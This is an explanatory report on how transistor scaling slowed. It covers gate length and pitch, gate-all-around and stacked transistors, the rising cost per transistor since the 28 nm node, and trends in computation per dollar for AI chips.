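The gate pitch of the 2 nm node gives a rough upper bound on its gate length. According to SemiWiki, gate pitch is the sum of the gate length, the width of a contact and the thickness of two spacers. In the 2020 roadmap, the final pitch of 38 nm consists of a 12 nm gate, a 14 nm contact and two 6 nm spacers. If contacts and spacers were already that small in 2025, a gate pitch of 42 to 45 nm would leave 16 to 19 nm for the gate. They are probably somewhat wider, which would make the gate shorter. Even so, gates are much longer than the 2 to 5 nm they would have reached by 2025 on the old trend.

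### How density rose while gate length stalled

Engineers build most logic out of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as combining two bits. A cell is some number of gate pitches wide and some number of metal pitches high. Each metal pitch of height is called a track, because it leaves room for one wire to run across the cell. Engineers can therefore make a cell smaller by moving the gates closer together, moving the wires closer together, or redesigning the cell to need fewer tracks.

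Most of the recent gain came from placing gates and wires closer together. From the first row of the table to the last, the area given by gate pitch times metal pitch fell by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, out of a total gain of 3.3. The rest came from changes to the cells.

Fins made some of those changes possible. A transistor often needs several fins side by side to carry enough current. A taller fin carries more, so designers could use fewer fins and make the cell shorter. The 2020 IRDS roadmap calls this fin depopulation. Designers also saved space by placing the gate's contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of to one side, and by narrowing the gaps between neighbouring cells.

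But fins could not get much thinner. Victor Moroz of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, told Lammers, a writer for Semiconductor Digest, that the width of a fin typically varies by about 0.6 nm because manufacturers carve fins out of the silicon. A fin thinner than about 3.5 nm may collapse. To keep nearly all the fins on a chip above that width, manufacturers have to aim for at least 5.5 nm. This also limited how short gates could be, since shorter gates need thinner channels.

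Gate-all-around transistors avoid the problem by laying the channel flat. Manufacturers grow the silicon sheets in layers, which lets them control the thickness much more precisely than carving does. Moroz put the variation in thickness at less than 0.2 nm. A stack of several sheets also carries more current than a single sheet of the same width. Intel and TSMC both presented gate-all-around production processes at an industry conference in December 2024 (Gianfagna, 2024, *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM*). TSMC's version is the 2 nm node in the table.

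The wiring has also changed. Power wires have traditionally shared the layers above the transistors with signal wires, taking up space in every cell. Intel's 18A process, which went into production in 2025, moves the power wires to the back of the chip. This frees space at the front for signal wires and lets the power wires be thicker, so they waste less energy.

The next step would be to stack whole transistors. Logic circuits pair n-type transistors, which turn on when the gate voltage is high, with p-type ones, which turn on when it is low. The two types now sit side by side, but in a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) one sits on top of the other, so the pair takes up much less of the chip's surface.

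Samavedam's slides allow an estimate of how much this would help. In them, cells of nanosheet transistors are five tracks high and cells of CFETs are three. At the middle of the projected range for 2 nm, a strip of a five-track cell one gate pitch wide covers 43.5 × 5 × 21, or about 4,600 square nanometres. At the middle of the range for the last node on the slides, the same strip of a three-track cell covers 38 × 3 × 14, or about 1,600 square nanometres. Density would rise 2.9 times, while the gate pitch would shrink by only 13%.

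CFETs are still laboratory devices. Intel made some with a gate pitch of 60 nm in 2023, according to I-Connect007, and TSMC presented a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at 48 nm a year later, according to Semiconductor Digest. CFETs were due in 2028 under the 2020 roadmap. They will have to be cheap enough as well as small enough, because stacking one transistor on another adds many manufacturing steps and a fault in either ruins both.

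### Memory cells almost stopped shrinking

A processor also needs fast on-chip memory, known as SRAM. Each SRAM cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors. The cell's area fell from 0.027 to 0.021 square micrometres between TSMC's 7 and 5 nm nodes, but did not fall further at N3E, a 3 nm node, even though logic became 1.6 times as dense. For 2 nm, TSMC has reported a density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre for complete memory blocks, which is a small improvement on 3 nm by historical standards.

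Memory cells have stalled partly because engineers had already packed them tightly. The cells had few tracks to remove and little wasted space, so most further gains had to come from smaller pitches. The 2020 IRDS roadmap attributes the slowdown to slower shrinking of the gate pitch and the spacing between fins. The six transistors in a cell also have to match closely, so small variations do more harm than in logic.

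When only the logic shrinks, the density of the whole chip rises much less. If logic takes up half of a chip's area, and memory and analog circuits take up the other half, making the logic 1.6 times as dense reduces the chip to 0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of its old area. The chip's density rises by only 23%, compared with 60% for the logic. An abstract in the VLSI Symposium's *2024 VLSI Program* (2024) goes further, calling it "not feasible" to shrink such mixed designs appreciably.

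Designers can partly avoid the problem by making memory on a separate chip, using an older and cheaper node, and joining it to the logic chip. Stacked transistors would help more directly, and the IRDS engineers expected them to reduce the area of SRAM significantly. Until stacked transistors arrive, a new node most benefits chips that are mostly logic.

### Which forecasts were right

Robert Colwell's forecast that 7 nm would be the last generation was the most clearly wrong, since three more have followed. The other forecasts are harder to judge because they were about different quantities.

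The Hewlett-Packard scientists were right that the trend in electrons per switch could not continue until 2020, but wrong to expect that quantum switches would be needed to keep raising the density. The industry avoided the barrier by departing from that trend. Gates stopped getting much shorter, fin- and sheet-shaped channels gave them more surface to act on, and the supply voltage fell slowly (the 2015 ITRS chapter describes it as harder to reduce than anything else). A switch therefore still uses far more than one electron. Zhirnov estimates that even a 9 nm gate would move about 50.

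Kurzweil was wrong about transistor size. In 2019 the shortest gates in production were around 18 nm long, or about 70 silicon atoms, and the only important dimension close to a few atoms was the thickness of some insulating layers. His date looks better if the end of Moore's law means that density stopped doubling every two years, but it is still slightly early, since density nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020.

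The 2015 roadmap was the most accurate about gate length. Its engineers expected gates to stop shrinking in about 2020, and by 2025 they had shrunk little, if at all. But pitches and cells kept getting smaller, so the press's version of the forecast, that transistors would stop shrinking altogether by 2021, was wrong. The engineers' remedy, stacking transistors in layers, had not reached production logic chips by 2025.

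The 12 nm gate in the 2016 white paper still looks reasonable, but the 24 nm gate pitch was far too optimistic. The gate pitch in 2024 was about 45 to 48 nm, nearly twice as large, and upright transistors never arrived. The engineers predicted the end of shrinking too early and overestimated how far it would go before then. They foresaw the move from fins to gate-all-around transistors, which they expected to begin after 2019.

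By 2020 the roadmap's targets had become much more modest. The 2015 and 2016 documents set a target of halving a circuit's area with each node, every two to three years. The 2020 edition set a target of a 30% reduction, which raises density by a factor of 1.43. At that rate density doubles every four to six years, close to what TSMC later achieved.

It is less clear that 12 nm is a physical limit. At the December 2024 conference, Intel presented a gate-all-around transistor with a 6 nm gate and a single silicon sheet as thin as 1.7 nm. Thinning the sheet improved the gate's control, but going below about 4 nm added very little, according to Semiconductor Digest. Intel is also studying channels only a few atoms thick for gates shorter than 10 nm. So shorter gates can work, as earlier simulations had suggested, but so far they have not offered enough extra speed and density for manufacturers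 to want them.

### Has another technology taken over?

Kurzweil did not expect the end of Moore's law to slow the growth of computation per dollar. In his account, every technology follows an S-curve: it improves exponentially, then levels off as little room for improvement remains. The pressure to find a replacement then increases, and a new technology continues the growth. He counted integrated circuits, the technology Moore's law describes, as the fifth in this series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. His evidence was a set of 49 machines from the twentieth century, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

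A failed prediction from 1949 gives this argument some support. A panel of experts in Popular Mechanics predicted that a computer as powerful as ENIAC, the room-sized machine of 1946, might one day need only 1,500 vacuum tubes and weigh 3,000 pounds. The transistor already existed, but the panel assumed that computers would still use vacuum tubes. People who predict the end of silicon could be making the same mistake.

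But five technologies give only four replacements, and Kurzweil identified them after the fact. Although a successor was ready each time, there may not always be one. The pressure to find a replacement raises research spending, but it doesn't guarantee that a better switch exists or that anyone can make it cheaply.

Kurzweil also made more specific predictions that are easier to check. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that at least twenty technologies were candidates to replace Moore's law, and that his favourite was carbon nanotubes built up in three dimensions. A few years later he expected chips to become three-dimensional in "Ten or 15 years", well before Moore's law ran out. Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube-based circuit would reach the market the following year.

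Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers, and later growth in computation per dollar came from transistors. Neither nanotube processors nor any other molecular device has replaced the silicon transistor in the same way. Gate-all-around transistors use the third dimension, but only within each transistor, and they are still silicon switches with a new shape.

Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, comes closest to what Kurzweil described. Manufacturers could not keep shrinking its flat cells, so they stacked them in layers. Flash with 64 layers was entering volume production when the 2016 IRDS white paper came out, and by 2020 manufacturers were producing flash with 96. Stacking therefore replaced shrinking in flash about when Kurzweil expected the third dimension to take over. But flash does not compute, and its cells are still silicon.

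Stacking suits storage better than logic because most storage cells are idle at any moment and give off little heat, whereas logic circuits are much busier. The 2020 IRDS roadmap projects that if engineers stacked more circuits on chips without raising the power per area, average clock speed would stall at 0.8 GHz by 2034. Three-dimensional logic could still be worthwhile at that speed because many more circuits would work in parallel, but stacking alone would not sustain the old rate of growth.

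Kurzweil's defenders could answer that his argument never depended on a new kind of switch. He preferred to measure speed per dollar rather than the number of transistors, and he counted improvements in design, such as doing many operations in parallel, as part of the trend. On that reading, chips specialised for graphics and AI could be the successor even though they use ordinary silicon transistors. This makes the claim much harder to refute, because almost any source of growth would count as a successor. The remaining prediction is that computation per dollar will keep doubling at least as fast as before, which can be tested only against the record of prices.

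## Why did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Transistors stopped getting cheaper because the price of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, began to rise about as fast as transistor density. For most companies that buy chips from a manufacturer, this happened between about 2012 and 2014, after the 28 nm node. Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling. Based on reported wafer prices, a transistor costs more at the 2 nm node than it did one generation earlier.

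### How wafer cost, density and yield set the cost of a transistor

The cost of a wafer has to be shared among the transistors on the chips that work:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable area × density × yield)

Usable area is the part of the wafer that holds complete chips, and yield is the fraction of chips that work.

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has 60,000 square millimetres of usable area, 200 million transistors per square millimetre and a yield of 80%. That makes 9.6 trillion working transistors, at $2.08 per billion. If the next node raises density by 15% and the wafer price by 50%, a billion transistors will cost $2.72, or 30% more (1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30). If the yield also falls to 70%, they will cost $3.11.

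For decades the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers partly offset the higher cost of each new node by occasionally moving to larger wafers. According to *Measuring Moore's Law*, the last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came in about 2002. Intel had expected 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node in 2012, but the industry never made the switch.

Hutcheson recalls in *Moore's Law broken?* that Moore said in the 1990s his law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%. Hutcheson argues that ordinary inflation is now enough to break the law, since 4% a year adds 8.2% to costs over two years, while density may grow by only 7%. But his argument holds only in current dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the transistor in this example still gets 6.5% cheaper.

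### The evidence for a stall at 28 nm

In March 2014, Or-Bach (2014) argued that manufacturers could go on doubling the number of transistors on a chip, "but not at lower cost". Or-Bach ran MonolithIC 3D, a company that promoted stacked chips as the alternative to shrinking, and so had an interest in the conclusion. The argument relied on other companies' charts, including cost estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Marvell (2020), a chip designer, showed investors a later set of IBS estimates:

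| Node | Cost of 100 million logic gates | Change from the previous node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | $4.01 | – |
| 65 nm | $2.82 | −30% |
| 45 nm | $1.94 | −31% |
| 28 nm | $1.30 | −33% |
| 20 nm | $1.42 | +9% |
| 16/14 nm | $1.43 | +1% |
| 10 nm | $1.45 | +1% |
| 7 nm | $1.52 | +5% |

A logic gate is a small circuit, typically of four transistors, not the gate electrode of a single transistor. The cost of 100 million gates rose by 17% from 28 nm to 7 nm. If these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, inflation accounts for about half of that rise. Inflation is much too small to explain the stall, because at the earlier rate of decline 100 million gates would have cost about 30 cents at 7 nm.

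Or-Bach expected whole chips to benefit even less than logic from the move from 28 nm to 16/14 nm, because on-chip memory would become only about 1.1 times as dense, compared with about 4 times for logic. On an average chip, memory took up more than 65% of the area, and analog and input/output circuits, which hardly shrink, took up more than 10%. A chip with 65% memory, 10% analog and input/output circuits, and 25% logic would shrink to 0.65 ÷ 1.1 + 0.10 + 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.75 of its old area, so a wafer that cost a third more would cancel the saving.

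Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, came to the same conclusion in December 2023 at IEDM, a leading conference on electronic devices. Semiconductor Digest quotes him as saying that transistor cost usually fell to 0.7 times the previous node's, but that this reduction "stalled at 28 nm" and the cost had been flat since. His chart showed the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28 nm, not in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the line as flat or even rising.

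These sources may provide less evidence than they seem to. Or-Bach and Marvell both used IBS estimates, and Shah used the same unit, so all three may rely on one consultancy's figures. *Measuring Moore's Law* also warns that the assumptions about products and volumes behind such charts are rarely stated.

But there is other evidence. Samsung, which makes chips itself, said in 2016 that it expected 28 nm to have the lowest cost per transistor of any node (Or-Bach, 2016, *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*). Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and waited five years to move their graphics chips beyond 28 nm. The research firm IC Insights estimated that foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, earned slightly more than twice as much revenue per wafer at 20 nm and below as at 28 nm (EEJournal, 2018). Their customers paid that revenue, so even a full doubling of transistor density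 would not have made each transistor cheaper for them.

Memory prices stopped falling at about the same time. South Korea's export prices for DRAM, the main memory of most computers, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. This doesn't prove that production costs had stopped falling, since by then three companies made most of the world's DRAM and probably faced less pressure to cut prices.

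### Intel's falling cost curve

Intel published the main evidence against a stall. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), Intel's head of manufacturing, agreed that the cost of processing an area of silicon was rising at an accelerating rate, but said that density was rising fast enough to keep the cost per transistor on its historical trend. In Intel's 2015 figures for investors, the cost per area rose by 29% from 22 nm to 14 nm while the area per transistor more than halved, so a transistor became about 38% cheaper.

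In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm notes that Intel's 2015 figures for its cost per transistor conflict with those it gave in 2012. The 2012 figures showed the cost falling by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by only about 18% a year after 2007. The 2015 figures showed it falling by 12 to 18% a year up to 2012 and faster after that. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density that left out the extra space needed for wiring.

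SemiWiki also doubted Intel's line because it stayed straight from 65 nm to 10 nm, even though the later nodes needed expensive extra steps to print their patterns.

Still, some of the gap between Intel and its rivals may have been real, because Intel made far more copies of each design. Every design needs its own set of masks, the stencils that carry the chip's pattern. Flamm puts the cost of a set at $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm, up from at most $700,000 at 130 nm. A 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer if it is used for 5,000 wafers, but $20,000 to $36,000 if it is used for only 500, which is several times the cost of processing the wafer.

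A chart described by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, shows the same effect. The cost per transistor kept falling for a product that sold 100 million units but was much flatter for one that sold 300,000. In an interview published by Marvell (2015), co-founder Sehat Sutardja said transistors were still getting cheaper, but the cost of masks was making new nodes unaffordable for many products.

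Intel's curve also measures a manufacturer's cost, while most of the evidence for a stall concerns what buyers pay. After adjusting for quality, Flamm found that Intel's list prices for desktop processors fell by only about 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. According to Intel's own figures, its cost per transistor was falling by 13 to 19% a year at the time. Intel was trying to raise its profit margins and faced little competition from AMD. Other economists dispute that list prices show what large customers paid.

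TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, also defended Moore's law in 2019, saying it was alive and well (Taipei Times, 2019). His statement was a general one about the industry's future and did not include a figure for cost per transistor.

PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects instead that graphics cards do not cost ten times as much as they did in 2012, even though a mid-range Nvidia graphics chip had 3.5 billion transistors then and its later counterpart had 35 billion. It argues that if transistors had stopped getting cheaper, the best desktop processors would cost several thousand dollars.

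The IBS figures suggest that silicon was for a long time such a small part of the retail price that it was hard to see when transistors stopped getting cheaper. At four transistors per gate, 3.5 billion transistors cost about $11 at 28 nm and 35 billion cost about $133 at 7 nm. A card that sells for several hundred dollars can absorb that increase without becoming ten times as expensive. The transistors in the article's desktop processors, about 2 billion in the older one and 25 billion in the newer, cost about $7 and $95, and the newer processor sells for about $550.

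### Why wafers became more expensive

Manufacturers print a chip's pattern by lithography, shining light through a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. For years the best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which cannot print lines less than about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. For chip generations below 28 or 22 nm, manufacturers had to build up the finest layers in several stages.

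Chipmakers can fit lines closer together by dividing the pattern between two masks. The wafer then goes through the lithography machine twice and has to be coated, developed and etched each time. They can also print temporary ridges, coat the sides and remove the ridges, which leaves two lines for each ridge. Both methods add steps, and each step takes machine time and can introduce faults.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines in one exposure. But Tom's Hardware puts the price of one machine at about $200 million and the cost of a leading factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that TSMC's first 3 nm process used EUV for about 25 layers, nearly twice as many as at 5 nm, and that some of them still needed more than one exposure. For the later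 version, N3E, TSMC cut the number of EUV layers to 19 by spacing the wires slightly farther apart, giving up some density for a cheaper wafer and better yield.

The next machines, called high-NA EUV, collect light from a wider range of angles and can print even finer lines. They cost $300 million to $400 million each, according to Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate*. Intel received its first one around the end of 2023, but TweakTown reports that TSMC does not expect to need them even for its A13 and A12 nodes, due in 2029. (The A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so A13 follows 2 nm and 1.4 nm in the sequence of names.) The machines are already on sale, so TSMC presumably considers the finer lines not yet worth the price.

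Hafnium insulators, fins and gate-all-around channels, which the industry adopted to reduce leakage, each added further manufacturing steps. To that extent, the physics of small transistors raised costs long before it stopped any transistor from working.

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a factory able to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16. Manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment in the last major transition, but they can reuse much less now because gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back of the chip require different machines.

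Design costs also grew. The research firm Gartner, cited in *Measuring Moore's Law*, estimated that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm in 2004 and $270 million at 16/14 nm in 2014. The 2014 cost comes to $2.70 per chip if a company sells 100 million chips and $900 per chip if it sells 300,000.

As factories became more expensive, fewer companies could afford them. Intel predicted in 2012 that by 2016 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC would make enough logic chips to justify building the most advanced factories. Having fewer manufacturers lets the remaining ones charge more for a wafer, though it doesn't raise the cost of producing one.

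### Wafer prices at 3 nm and 2 nm

Patel and Ahmad estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than a 5 nm wafer. In TSMC's densest layout, N3E fits 1.56 times as many transistors into the same area, so each transistor costs about 13% less (1.35 ÷ 1.56 = 0.87). They called this the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years. A typical chip that combines logic, memory and analog circuits becomes only about 1.3 times as dense, so its transistors cost about 4% more.

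A forum post on SemiWiki gives a price of $30,000 or more for a 2 nm wafer, compared with about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. These prices and TSMC's 15% density gain are the numbers used in the example above, where a transistor becomes 30% more expensive.

Neither price is official. In *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, Sims attributes the $20,000 figure for 3 nm to the trade publication DigiTimes. Patel and Ahmad rejected that figure when it first appeared. If 3 nm wafers cost less than $20,000 and 2 nm wafers cost $30,000, the cost per transistor rises by more than 30%.

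Bajarin places the break in the transistor cost trend at 2 nm and says costs were roughly flat at earlier nodes, with marginal improvements. Using a model, he estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, though he is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures.

The $11 figure looks high. Shilov's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* lists density gains that multiply to about 1.6 over those three steps. If the cost per transistor doubled, each square millimetre of working silicon would cost about 3.3 times as much. Factory costs have not quite doubled, so the rest of the increase would have to come from lower yields, which affect large chips most because each is more likely to contain a fault, or from wafer prices rising faster than costs.

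Buyers may soon have a cheaper option from Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that plans to charge about $20,000 for a 2 nm-class wafer when it launches in 2027, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). If its density and yield matched TSMC's, a transistor would cost about 13% less than on a $20,000 wafer at 3 nm. But Rapidus has yet to show that it can produce such wafers in volume, and a low yield would cancel the discount.

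TSMC plans to raise its prices by 5 to 10% in 2027, depending on the node, according to a Nikkei Asia article cited in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026). The increase covers nodes below 7 nm and older ones such as 28 nm and 16 nm, though it was unclear whether it includes 2 nm.

### How much of the increase is production cost?

Only production costs can reflect the difficulty of making smaller transistors. If TSMC charges more because its customers have no other supplier, physical limits are not the cause of the increase, and it could disappear if demand weakens or a competitor catches up.

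Factory costs give a rough estimate of how much production costs rose. Patel and Ahmad calculated that the investment per wafer of monthly capacity rose by 38 to 55% from 5 nm to 3 nm, and Bajarin's figures give a rise of 75 to 88% from 5 nm to 2 nm. Together, these figures imply a rise of 13 to 36% from 3 nm to 2 nm. If all other production costs rose at the same rate, making a 2 nm transistor would cost between 2% less and 18% more than making a 3 nm one. Reported wafer prices imply a 30% higher price per transistor, so pricing power probably explains a good part of the increase.

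This estimate combines two analysts' figures and could easily be wrong, especially if material costs or the number of process steps grew faster than investment. But in the same comparison for the previous node, from 5 nm to 3 nm, wafer prices rose by about 35%, slightly less than investment per wafer. Prices seem to have risen faster than costs only at 2 nm, when demand for AI chips was very strong.

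Wang (2026) reports in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* that AI demand has given both companies more leverage over prices. Bajarin argues that AI companies can accept more expensive transistors because they judge a chip by how much it earns. He thinks the high cost would have drastically slowed the move to new nodes without AI.

TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and Sohail's article lists rising costs for materials, equipment and overseas factories. These costs are real, but they do not link the planned price increase to the limits of shrinking. 28 nm transistors are also getting more expensive, even though they are no harder to make than in 2012.

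### Did the economic limit come before the quantum one?

For most buyers, the economic limit came before the quantum limit. The cost per transistor stopped falling at its old rate between 2012 and 2014, 6 to 13 years before the forecast period of 2020 to 2025. Intel's gates were then 20 to 26 nm long, far above the 5 to 10 nm at which tunnelling takes over, and production gates had probably not shrunk to that length even by 2025.

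The date is less certain for companies with very large production runs. If Intel's figures are right, its cost per transistor kept falling until at least 2014, and Patel and Ahmad's estimate implies that the densest logic was still getting slightly cheaper at 3 nm. On that evidence, the economic limit arrived only with 2 nm in 2025, within the forecast period. But a saving of 13% at one node is less than half the 30% or more that each node used to bring. If cheaper transistors had been the only source of growth in computation per dollar, the slowdown should have begun by about 2014, well before the forecasters expected it.

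## Has the doubling of computation per dollar slowed?

Growth in computation per dollar had slowed for ordinary processors well before 2020, but there is no clear slowdown for the chips that now do most AI computing. For those chips, computation per dollar doubled about every two years up to 2025, close to the average rate since 1940. They became more expensive to rent in 2026, mainly because they were in short supply.

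### The measurements side by side

In the oldest study in the table below, from 2001, the economist William Nordhaus measured the speed of ordinary processors in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction may be an arithmetic step or something simpler, such as copying a number. Epoch AI's 2022 study of graphics chips lists Nordhaus's result as a tenfold rise in computation per dollar every 5.3 years, or a doubling every 1.6 years.

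AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) reports that computation per dollar had recently been growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years (doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years), compared with tenfold every four years in the longer term (doubling every 1.2 years). Both rates come from a footnote that gives neither the type of hardware nor the method, so they deserve less weight than the other estimates.

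In a 2022 study, Epoch AI combined two existing datasets into a list of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each chip's speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted a steady growth rate. By this estimate, speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for all the chips, every 2.07 years for the 26 that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for those that offered the most speed per dollar in a given month.

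Epoch AI suspects that the machine-learning rate is faster than the overall rate partly because researchers switched from middling chips to the best ones. The sample has only 26 chip models, so the difference could also be due to chance.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied only Nvidia's datacentre chips. They collected specifications for 102 models from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose by 62% a year and prices by 15%, so computation per dollar rose by about 41% a year (1.62 ÷ 1.15 = 1.41) and doubled every 2.0 years. For 32-bit numbers, it doubled every 2.5 years. The paper's headline doubling times of 1.43 and 1.67 years are for speed alone.

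Epoch AI's 2026 analysis covered 24 kinds of chip and gave more weight to those that sold most. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined speed of all these chips sold by what buyers had spent on them. A trend fitted to the 12 quarterly averages gives growth of 49% a year in speed per dollar.

| Study | Period | Chips | Speed | Price | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
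| Nordhaus | up to 2001 | ordinary processors | instructions per second | – | 1.6 years |
| AI Impacts, longer term | – | – | FLOP/s | – | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, recent | years before 2017 | – | FLOP/s | – | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, all models | 2006–2021 | 470 graphics chips | 32-bit | one price per model | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, machine learning | 2006–2021 | 26 graphics chips | 32-bit | one price per model | 2.07 years |
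| Epoch AI, best value each month | 2006–2021 | 57 graphics chips | 32-bit | one price per model | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia datacentre chips | 16-bit | launch price, current dollars | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia datacentre chips | 32-bit | launch price, current dollars | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2008–2025 | Nvidia datacentre chips with few 64-bit units | 64-bit | launch price, current dollars | 14.4 years |
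| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | operations × bits | estimated purchase price, 2025 dollars | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4–2.3) |

### Why the doubling times differ

Much of the spread comes from how many bits long the numbers are. Multiplying operations by bits, as Epoch AI does in its 2026 analysis, corrects for this only if halving the length doubles the speed. It usually does, but not on Nvidia's B300, released in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the chip's peak speed as 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which is 3.1 times as many. Even after multiplying by bits, the 4-bit figure is 56% higher than the 8-bit one.

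Epoch AI seems to count the 4-bit speed when it compares the GB300, a version of the same chip, with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has about 200 times the performance, so it gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar. The P100 did about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 304 trillion when multiplied by bits. Two hundred times that is about 61,000 trillion, which is near the 4-bit score and far from the 8-bit one.

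The choice changes the doubling time. A 37-fold gain in nine years is a doubling every 1.7 years. At 16 bits, the newer chip does about 2,250 trillion operations per second, 118 times as many as the P100. Dividing by the 5.5-fold increase in price gives a gain of about 21 times per dollar, or a doubling every 2.0 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same rate for 16-bit numbers, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to in the table.

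The 16-bit growth rate in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study also mixes precisions, because Nvidia's datacentre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and the study uses the 32-bit speed for older models. The trend therefore includes a one-off gain from the arrival of 16-bit arithmetic. It also includes the gain from tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia added in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the speed of tensor cores as soon as a chip has them, because these units take up space on the chip that ordinary units could use. Epoch AI's earlier studies treated the two kinds of unit separately, which is one reason they found growth of 30% a year while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41%.

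Some of Nvidia's chips can also skip zeros. Their peak speed doubles if at least two of every four numbers are zero, and using that higher speed shortens the estimated doubling time from 2.0 to 1.7 years. Few programs outside AI use data like this.

Adjusting for inflation matters less. Del Sozzo and colleagues use current dollars. With inflation of 2 to 3% a year, their estimate of 41% annual growth would rise to 44 or 45% in constant dollars, and the doubling time would fall from 2.0 to 1.9 years. The same adjustment raises the estimate in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis from 45% to 49%.

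A bigger worry is that nobody knows exactly what most buyers paid. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its best datacentre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out a third of their models because they had no price for them. In their data, the release date accounts for 91% of the variation in 16-bit speed but only 54% of the variation in price, so the trend per dollar is less certain than the trend in speed. Epoch AI instead estimates one typical price per chip from reported deals and executives' statements. It varies the price over time only for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

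Results also depend on whether a study weights every chip model equally or by sales. Nvidia's H20, designed mainly for export to countries under US restrictions, gives about a third as much computation per dollar as the H100. Equal weighting would count it as much as the H100, but Epoch AI's 2026 analysis weights chips by sales, and the H20 fell from about a tenth of spending in early 2025 to nothing by the end of that year. Leaving it out would raise average computation per dollar for the first quarter of 2025 by about 9%, so some of that year's growth came from the H20 leaving the market.

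Mixing types of hardware can distort a trend even more. AI Impacts estimated that cheap hardware in 2017 gave between 0.3 and 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The average AI chip at the end of 2025 gave about 88 billion on 16-bit numbers. Computation per dollar would have doubled every 5.2 years if measured from the top of the 2017 range, or every year if measured from the bottom. Neither figure is a real trend, because the 2017 hardware and the 2025 chips have little in common.

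Different methods can also give closer results than they first seem to. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, who worked on the productivity effects of AI, found that the price of a given amount of graphics-chip speed fell by about 24% a year. That is a 32% rise in computation per dollar (1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32), almost the same as the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit numbers. But Baily, Byrne and colleagues also report that speed rose by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%, which would make the rise only 24%. Their doubling time is therefore between 2.5 and 3.2 years. They included gaming and laptop chips and left out tensor cores, so a slower rate would not be surprising.

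### How much the choice of years matters

The 49% in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis is an average of two different periods. Computation per dollar grew by 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, and then roughly doubled each year. If the analysis had stopped in mid-2024, it would have given a doubling time of about 12 years, and many readers would have taken this as proof that the forecast had come true.

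Average computation per dollar rose while buyers switched from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next. The chips themselves did not stop improving and then improve suddenly. In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending went on the H100 and its close relative the H200. Their price had fallen only slightly since 2023, and buyers were getting more and more copies of the same chip. By the last quarter of 2025, 79% of spending went on the next generation, Blackwell, which gives about 1.8 to 2.3 times as much computation per dollar.

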